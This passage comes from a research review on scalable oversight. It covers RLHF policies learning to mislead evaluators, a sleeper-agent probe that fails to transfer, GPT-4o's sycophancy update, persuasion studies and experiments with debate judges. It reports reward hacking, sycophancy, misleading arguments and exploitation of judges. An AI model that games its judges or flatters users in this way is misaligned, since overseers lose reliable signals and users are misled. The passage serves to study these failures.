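In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policies for true correctness instead. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards, so RL alone doesn't explain the main result.

### A detector that failed to transfer

Researchers often study deception in models they have deliberately made deceptive. Wen and colleagues tested whether a detector that works on such a model also works on one that learned through RLHF to mislead people.

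The deliberately deceptive model was a "sleeper agent", fine-tuned to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had built a probe for it that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then measured how strongly the activations for each program pointed in the direction of that difference. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is how often it would rank a random flawed program as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing would give 50%.

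Wen and colleagues replaced the simple difference with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on the RLHF policy.

One possible explanation is that a sleeper agent's activations reflect the trigger, while the RLHF policy has no comparable internal sign that an answer is wrong, perhaps because a small model lacks the information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The experiment covers only one type of detector, so others might do better. Still, a developer who relied on the probe's near-perfect score on the sleeper agent would have expected protection that the probe did not provide.

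### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues described their method as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after inspecting the code and rerunning one of the question-answering experiments.

They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without the passage. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not check its answers, training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded good.

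With the original settings, Chandna and colleagues also saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. Their trained policies picked the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The researchers attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but one of their experiments counts against this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the original decline. They also ran no human study, and people might still be misled by a policy whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays near chance.

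Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, because a person in a hurry can't check a long passage either. They added that truncation is common in training software, and that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. The comparison with hurried people is partly fair, since a typical QuALITY passage would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the evaluators had three minutes. But it only justifies using a poorly informed judge, not hiding most of the passage from the policy. Wen and colleagues also did not mention in the paper that the passages had been cut.

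This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The rise in false positives from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the better evidence that training on a weak substitute for human judgment can also fool people. The increases on the questions may be weak evidence about RLHF in which the policy and the judge can both read the passage.

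*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that ratings and honesty also diverged on other tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' approval. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

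OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update. Its RL combines many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

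Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on prepared datasets (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked good, including those on behavior. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

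Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The investigation as published in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return daily.

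Unlike the usual static test of a judge, the A/B test showed users answers from the trained model. It still failed, because users' approval was both part of the reward and the measure of success. If people tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, training on their clicks makes the model more agreeable, and this looks like an improvement in a test based on their preferences. Catching the problem required a measure of sycophancy that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

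People may also judge a model differently after using it longer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The case is weak evidence about how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without that signal. It also gave no figures for sycophancy before and after the update.

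### Prompting and selection for persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison between prompting a model and optimizing it. Its experiments included 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect was the difference in final opinion between participants whom a model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

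The simplest prompt, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 points. A prompt to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Some prompts based on theories of persuasion, such as one to appeal to the listener's moral values, moved opinion less than the simplest prompt did.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods that they call post-training. In the first, they fine-tuned open models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, which changed the models' weights. In the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and this reward model picked one. The second method is best-of-N selection. They did not use RL to make any model more persuasive.

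Imitation added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Selection by the reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3, about as much as switching from the simple prompt to the facts-and-evidence prompt. For models that companies had already post-trained, selection added 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much.

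The researchers used a language model with web search to check the factual claims in these conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The facts-and-evidence prompt reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. Post-training by selection reduced that share by 2.2 points in the open models, while post-training by imitation raised it by 4.9 points.

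Prompting and selection both increased persuasion at least partly by adding claims. Across the prompts, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The errors seem to have been a side effect. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

A study that only prompted models would therefore have correctly predicted that selection leads to more claims, more persuasion and less accuracy. It would not have reliably predicted how much accuracy would fall, though the prompting and selection figures come from different models.

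The largest fall in accuracy was between two versions of GPT-4o, whose training the researchers didn't control. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions were thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training, but OpenAI has not disclosed what that training rewarded.

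RL could move a model further from its original behavior than this selection does, since choosing from 12 candidates adds at most 1.6 nats of KL divergence per reply, or about 11 nats over seven replies. Newer models may also be more persuasive to begin with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

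The persuasion experiments can't show how well people would do as judges during such training, because nobody asked the participants to look for false claims. Wen and colleagues did ask their evaluators to look for mistakes, but they used similar people and the same time limits within each task, which leaves open whether experts, or people with more time, would have resisted the trained policies better. They also trained against substitutes for human verdicts. A policy trained on the evaluators' own verdicts could adapt to errors that the substitutes don't share, though evaluators who kept seeing its answers might learn to recognise how it misleads them.

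## Debate about a text the judge cannot read

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to find the policy's mistakes on their own. In a debate, a second model earns reward by pointing mistakes out to the judge. Much of the research on whether this helps uses QuALITY, a set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used in one of their two tasks. Some researchers have prompted models to debate these questions and others have trained models to win such debates, so we can compare results from prompted and trained debaters.

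### How the debates work

The debaters read a short story, usually science fiction, and a question about it with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The judge sees the question and the answers but not the story. This makes the judge weaker than the debaters even when all three are the same model. The setup imitates a future in which models have information that their supervisors lack.

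Each debater must defend an assigned answer, whether or not it is correct. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each debate had three rounds. Both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time in each round, after reading each other's arguments from any earlier rounds. After the last round, the judge read the whole transcript and picked an answer.

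Debaters support their arguments with quotations. A program looks for each one in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labels it verified if it finds an exact match. The researchers tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. The check doesn't prevent a debater from quoting a real sentence misleadingly or leaving out an inconvenient one.

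The comparison is again consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to a consultancy judge. Outside these experiments, though, nobody assigns the model a wrong answer half the time.

### Prompted debaters

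Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for the arguments and compared judge accuracy under three conditions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much of the gap between that judge and one with no help.

The researchers also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive, using two methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. In best-of-N, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which had no access to the story, read each version beside a dummy reply that merely insisted on the other answer, then kept the most convincing version. In critique-and-refinement, a model that could read the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of an argument, GPT-4-Turbo chose the most helpful one, and the debater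 revised its argument.

By applying these methods to four language models, Khan and colleagues produced 20 debaters of varying skill. They ran a tournament and gave each debater a chess-style (Elo) rating. They also calculated separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. If A is the first of these ratings minus the second, the formula for the judge's expected accuracy when a debater faces a copy of itself is:

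accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of 200 points. If a debater improved equally at defending correct and incorrect answers, it would beat its old opponents more often, but the judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of it would stay the same. Accuracy rises only if the debater improves more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones.

It did in this tournament. The advantage grew with a debater's overall rating. On a separate set of 400 questions, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

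That trend partly reflects differences between strong and weak models, since the choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than either method did. But it also appeared among best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 alone. The same model selected the arguments and judged the debates, so selection might have favoured arguments that exploited the judge's weaknesses. However, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were also more accurate with stronger debaters when they judged the same debates. The trend was weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments.

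In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models, which their developers had trained to be honest, already argued well for correct answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. Half of all consultants defend a wrong answer, so a judge that always agrees with the consultant is right exactly half the time. A judge that agrees 90% of the time must accept at least 80% of the wrong consultants, so it can't be right more than 60% of the time. In general, when a judge agrees more than 50% of the time, its accuracy can be at most 150% minus its rate of agreement. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*,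 Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with their strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Debate has no such limit, because the judge has to reject one of the two debaters.

Human judges who got a consultancy wrong had usually failed to get the consultant to reveal the evidence against its answer (74% of cases). In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Better debaters could fix that problem, but a better consultant with a wrong answer would only hide the evidence more skilfully.

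Prompted models can also make debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues found that models defending wrong answers often admitted that the other side was right. If they always did this, the judge would score 100% without learning how to evaluate arguments. Training debaters to win would remove this apparent success. The researchers reduced the problem by using tempting wrong answers and by tuning the debaters' prompts for persuasiveness instead of judge accuracy.

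Kenton and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. They used QuALITY and two other tasks in which only the debaters could see a text, as well as tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics. On the hidden-text tasks, debate again gave higher accuracy than consultancy or no help, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than with no help. Every judge did best when it could read the text.

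Judges were again more accurate with stronger debaters on these tasks, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive without noticeably improving the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had used this selection as a stand-in for training, so they called the result a mildly negative sign for training. The evidence is weak, because choosing from four arguments changes the debater's behavior only slightly, adding at most 0.6 nats of KL divergence per argument.

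### Training debaters to win

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters with RL. Radhakrishnan first ran prompted experiments to decide whether training was worthwhile. The debater had to argue sensibly for both correct and incorrect answers, best-of-N had to make it more persuasive, and a judge that read the arguments had to beat one that saw only the question and answers. The results were good enough to go ahead with training.

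The debates had only one turn, so neither side could reply to the other. The debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote an argument for each answer. The judge scored each answer, and the difference between the scores became the winning argument's reward and the losing argument's penalty. At the same time, Radhakrishnan trained the judge to predict the correct answers from the arguments.

RL made the debater more persuasive, and adding best-of-N made it more persuasive still. The judge was also trained, on correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps. That gain reflects the judge's training, because the figures compare versions of the judge, each averaged over debaters of different strengths. For any given version of the judge, debater strength had no strong effect on accuracy. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Radhakrishnan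 did not test consultancy, so this work can't show whether training preserves debate's advantage over it.

Radhakrishnan saw a small case of reward hacking before he began training the judge as well. The debater learned stock phrases that the judge rewarded. For example, when it defended a wrong answer, it began by conceding that the correct one might seem right at first glance. The criteria for the prompted experiments did not cover such phrases. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem, but this required questions with known answers, which developers would not have for the tasks where they most need debate.

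In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies to make a calibrated judge. A calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The original GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained to persuade it. The researchers wanted a judge that took into account that half of all consultants defend the wrong answer.

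The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The researchers first taught it to imitate transcripts of people and GPT-4 debating, then trained it with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Raychev and colleagues used for creative writing. DPO makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model, and limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

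The pairs came from self-play, in which the model debated a copy of itself over two turns. On each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. This produced four complete debates for the judge to score. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that debater's answer across the debates that contained the speech.

Arnesen and colleagues used how much better one speech did than the other, whereas standard DPO uses only which one did better. With their settings, if one speech left the judge 80% confident and the alternative left it 60% confident, the training target was to prefer the first with 80% probability. If the alternative left it 78% confident, the target was only 53%.

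The final debater beat the version from before DPO in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points, although training never rewarded the debater for helping the judge find the correct answer. The researchers trained consultants in a similar way. The judge agreed with the consultants 36% of the time before DPO and about half the time afterwards, but its accuracy showed no clear trend.

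Training also changed how the debaters and consultants argued. Debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

To see whether the models had learned to exploit the judge they trained against, the researchers showed their arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants' methods seem to have depended more on the quirks of the judge they trained against.

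### Where debate's advantage comes from

Ordinary consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the judge hears only one side. Arnesen and colleagues therefore added two stronger baselines, using the same trained consultants. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately evaluates a consultant for each answer, and the researchers combine the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

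| Procedure | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate has a nine-point advantage over single consultancy. Four of those points come from the judge reading a case for each answer, and three more come from reading the two cases together. Only the remaining two depend on the debaters' training or on their seeing each other's arguments.

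Debaters' replies to each other seem to contribute little. The judge was as accurate after one turn as after two, and Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found that extra rounds of debate did not help.

The one-turn experiments isolate the effect of training, because one-turn debate and double consultancy are the same procedure at test time. In both, the judge reads one speech for each answer, and neither speaker has seen the other's speech. Before DPO, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant could have been chance. The difference must come from training, so a study that only prompted models couldn't have found it. A debater was rewarded when its speech looked better than an opposing speech, so unsupported claims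 may have helped it less than they helped a consultant, which had no opponent.

### What the prompted results predicted

| Study | How the debaters improved | Judge | Effect on accuracy in debate | Effect on accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stronger models, best-of-N, critique | Prompted | Increase | Decrease |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Stronger models, best-of-4 | Prompted | Small increase, none clearly due to best-of-4 | Not tested |
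| Radhakrishnan | RL, best-of-N | Trained alongside the debater | No strong effect | Not tested |
| Arnesen and colleagues | DPO | Calibrated, then fixed | Increase of four points | No clear trend |

The debate result pointed the same way in Arnesen and colleagues' training as in the prompted studies, but not clearly in Radhakrishnan's. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time weren't capable enough. If so, the judge may have been the weak part, since Arnesen and colleagues succeeded with a small debater and a GPT-4-level judge. Khan and colleagues had also found that stronger judges were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. But this explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different training methods.

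The four-point gain could not have been predicted from the prompted studies. One found a clear trend, but it combined the effects of better models and more selection. The other found that mild selection made no noticeable difference. Neither shows how much DPO a given amount of selection corresponds to.

Debate also kept its advantage over consultancy, but the size depended heavily on the judge. The advantage was 22 points with Khan and colleagues' model judge, 10 with people and 9 with Arnesen and colleagues' calibrated judge. People reached 78% accuracy in consultancy, which by the arithmetic above means they agreed with consultants at most 72% of the time, so they must have been much less trusting than the model judge. Human verdicts therefore predicted the trained result better than the model judge's did, although the close match may be partly luck, since the debaters and questions differed.

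The judge's calibration may also explain why accuracy fell in one consultancy experiment but not the other. Michael, one of the researchers who trained the debaters, says in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that Khan and colleagues' judge was "way too exploitable by consultancy". In the DPO experiment, agreement rose only to about 50%, a rate that does not limit accuracy. If longer training had pushed agreement to 85%, accuracy could not have exceeded 65%, so accuracy might have fallen with more training than the researchers tried. Training consultants against the original GPT-4-Turbo would show how much calibration mattered, but Arnesen and colleagues did not report such a run.

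### Questions this task can't answer

The researchers assign the answers, so these experiments can measure judge accuracy but not proposal accuracy. Michael says in the talk that supervisors had become more accurate, but that researchers still needed to show that debate could train models to be more accurate.

The hidden text also makes the judge's task unusual, because a quotation can often settle a question about a story, while no equally simple check exists for a research plan or a long mathematical argument. Khan and colleagues found that the judge was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments, so much of the benefit may come from the quotation checker. Kenton and colleagues argued that giving debaters information the judge lacks makes it hard to test the advantages that theory predicts for debate, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments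 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the point. In particular, if replies hardly affect the verdict, these experiments provide little evidence for Irving and colleagues' hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

The experiments also used old models (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 3, from 2023 and 2024). Newer models may be much better at choosing genuine quotations that support a wrong answer. The honest side would improve too, but these experiments can't show which side would gain more.

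## Prompted debate on mathematics, code and logic

The judge of a debate on a mathematics problem or a logic puzzle, unlike a QuALITY judge, has the same information as the debaters and is only less able to use it. This is closer to how developers hope to use debate, so results from prompted models on such tasks are a natural guide to whether debate training is worthwhile.

### Debate compared with the judge's own answer

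In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest set of these tests. Besides the hidden-text tasks, they used five text tasks with nothing hidden: school mathematics (GSM8K), artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), exam questions (MMLU), very hard science questions (GPQA) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A sixth task used college-level questions with images. Each question had two possible answers. The debater was again Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was the strongest of the four judges.

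On the text tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but consultancy is again a weak baseline. The judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat, and the results against it were mixed. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was no weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges because they were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak. They concluded that debate had a small advantage or none.

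Using stronger debaters also made less difference than on the hidden-text tasks. The debaters' persuasiveness ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy varied little between debaters. The judge could work on these problems itself, so it may have depended less on what the debaters wrote.

The judge's reasoning seems to have been the main obstacle on the logic puzzles. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong and found that it had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, so better debating would not have helped much in those cases.

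One comparison was more encouraging for training. It covered only debates in which one debater defended the answer it would have chosen itself, and consultancies in which the consultant did the same. On tasks without a hidden text, the judge was about equally accurate in both but made different errors. In consultancy, it accepted the consultant's choice about as often when the choice was wrong as when it was right. In debate, it rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones. If these verdicts were used as rewards, debate would favour correct answers more clearly than consultancy, which would barely favour them.

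### A critic that may agree

In those debates, the second debater had to oppose the first even when the first was right. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes this requirement. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic (the same model in another role) decides whether to agree with it. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so it never has to argue for an answer it would not have given.

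The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and about 740 olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted solutions that were correct) and recall (the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted). The F1 score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way from the solutions the judge rejected. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 37.8 out of 100.

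The table gives macro-F1 for four formats. In the "one critique" format, the judge sees the solution and the critic's opening statement, but no later speeches. The last column gives the gain in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to full debate. An asterisk marks gains that could easily be due to chance.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Accuracy gain (points) |
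|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 | +1.3* |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 | +0.6* |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 | +2.5 |
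| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 | +1.5* |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. But the "solution alone" column may be a better baseline for someone planning a training run, since a judge in RLAIF often reads only the answer. The mathematics results look much weaker against that baseline. The gpt-oss judge did no better with a full debate than with the solution alone, so debate beat consultancy for that judge only because the consultant's speeches did harm. The smallest judge did worse with a full debate than with no speeches.

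Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. For the larger Qwen models on code, accuracy rose by 7.6 points, while balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions, rose by 14.3. Since 73.7% of the solutions were correct, these figures imply that the judge rejected about 28 percentage points more of the wrong solutions and accepted correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the policy for producing it.

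### When the critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the paper on the five code and logic pairings, tests both parts of its explanation: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic writes.

Debate made no difference in two of the five pairings, even though the debater in all five was better at checking solutions than at producing them. In those two, the critic classified solutions no better than the judge did on its own, so the critic had little to add.

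The researchers also counted how often the judge had done its own checking in transcripts where it reached the right verdict. The larger Qwen judge did so in 94–99% of these transcripts in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the consultancy transcripts but only 31% of the debate transcripts, where it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

Elasky and colleagues give an example of each behaviour. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program did not rule out totals that were too small, and the judge accepted it without a critique. The critic pointed out that the total can never be below 2*n* − 1, so a tree with three nodes can't have a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program. In another problem, the critic correctly reported that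 the code failed when *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for *n* = 0 missing from the code, and accepted the program.

With five pairings, this explanation is only a reasonable hypothesis. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each is necessary.

There is also some evidence that successful judges do not really check the critic. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own, as it would if the judge copied the critic. The judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong, with recall falling from 0.88 to 0.47 for the judge in the larger Qwen pairing, from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smallest judge. Some of this fall is expected because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. The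 judge and critic also came from the same model family and may share blind spots. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly accepting the critic's verdict, even though it is prompted to verify the solution itself. In training, a proposer facing such a judge could earn reward by fooling the critic.

The size of debate's advantage also depended on the judge and its prompt. On code, the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 was 14.0 points higher with debate than with consultancy. A simpler judge prompt reduced this lead to 7.3 points, and replacing the judge with the 122B model reduced it to 3.3. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points and could have been due to chance. The score with debate barely changed across these tests, and the lead shrank because the judge got better at evaluating consultancies.

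The same group, Elasky and Nakasako, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in February 2026. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of their 16 conditions. They used smaller models and, in half the conditions, two proposers with competing solutions. In one coding condition, the judge endorsed 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no speeches. They thought that two confident debaters made the judge assume one of them must be right. In their later paper, they instead blame faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the benchmark, which can cause a correct program to be marked wrong. By June, developers therefore had some reason to try training with debate, although the February results had given them good reason not to.

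### Rebuttals

In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94–99% of the time. On mathematics, both Qwen judges scored slightly higher with one critique than with a full debate. Extra rounds did not help in the earlier debate studies either.

The benefit also was not simply due to reading more text. Giving the Qwen judges on code a second consultant with its own solution did not clearly improve the larger judge's performance and worsened the smaller one's. A single critique seems to provide most of the help these judges can use.

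### Is this still debate?

Julian Michael, who had helped to train the QuALITY debaters, raised two objections in the comments on the post. He worried that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided between "right" and "wrong". For example, if half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 40. Judges accept more solutions in consultancy, so the measure could make debate look better than it is.

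Elasky and colleagues agreed that this was a possible problem and calculated its effect. For the larger Qwen models on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 49.8 and 48.7, a difference of about one point, compared with the actual difference of 14 points. They also used Youden's J, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. A judge that guesses at random scores zero however many solutions it accepts. On this measure, debate still had a significant advantage in the same five pairings.

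This answers the objection, and J is also the more useful number for training. If a solution earns a reward of 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, J is how much more a correct solution earns, on average, than a wrong one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes a similar measure, the extra reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer rather than the false one.

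Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary. He thought the setup sounded like "a scaffolded grader", a judge with some extra help, and that research on overseeing stronger models should test the adversarial case. The researchers accepted the description. They had allowed agreement to make the comparison with consultancy as fair as possible, and they hoped to train models in both kinds of debate. In their proposed reward scheme, the proposer and critic compete when they disagree. When they agree, both lose reward if they are wrong and earn nothing otherwise.

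The evidence from prompted models favours cooperation. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models that had given different answers to expert-level questions to find the source of their disagreement, and allowed either to change its mind. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when each model had to keep defending its first answer. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Michael's objection is strongest here, because training for reward may remove that good behaviour. A critic that earns reward by winning has a reason to invent a flaw in a correct solution, which a prompted critic usually lacks.

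### What the results suggest about training

Taken at face value, these studies support three forecasts.

- **Debate will help little unless the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions.** This forecast has the most direct support, but the critic's advantage can change during training. If the policy also plays the critic and the judge's weights stay fixed, a critic that starts with no advantage may acquire one.
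- **Rebuttals are unnecessary, and a single critique will do.** Prompted models may simply not know how to use later turns, and training could teach them. Rebuttals could also become more valuable if critics learn to make false objections that the proposer needs to answer.
- **The weakest judges will gain least.** Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B both fit this pattern. A judge as capable as the debaters also gains little, so the largest benefit should come somewhere in between.

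The last forecast may not apply to human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy did not improve it. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

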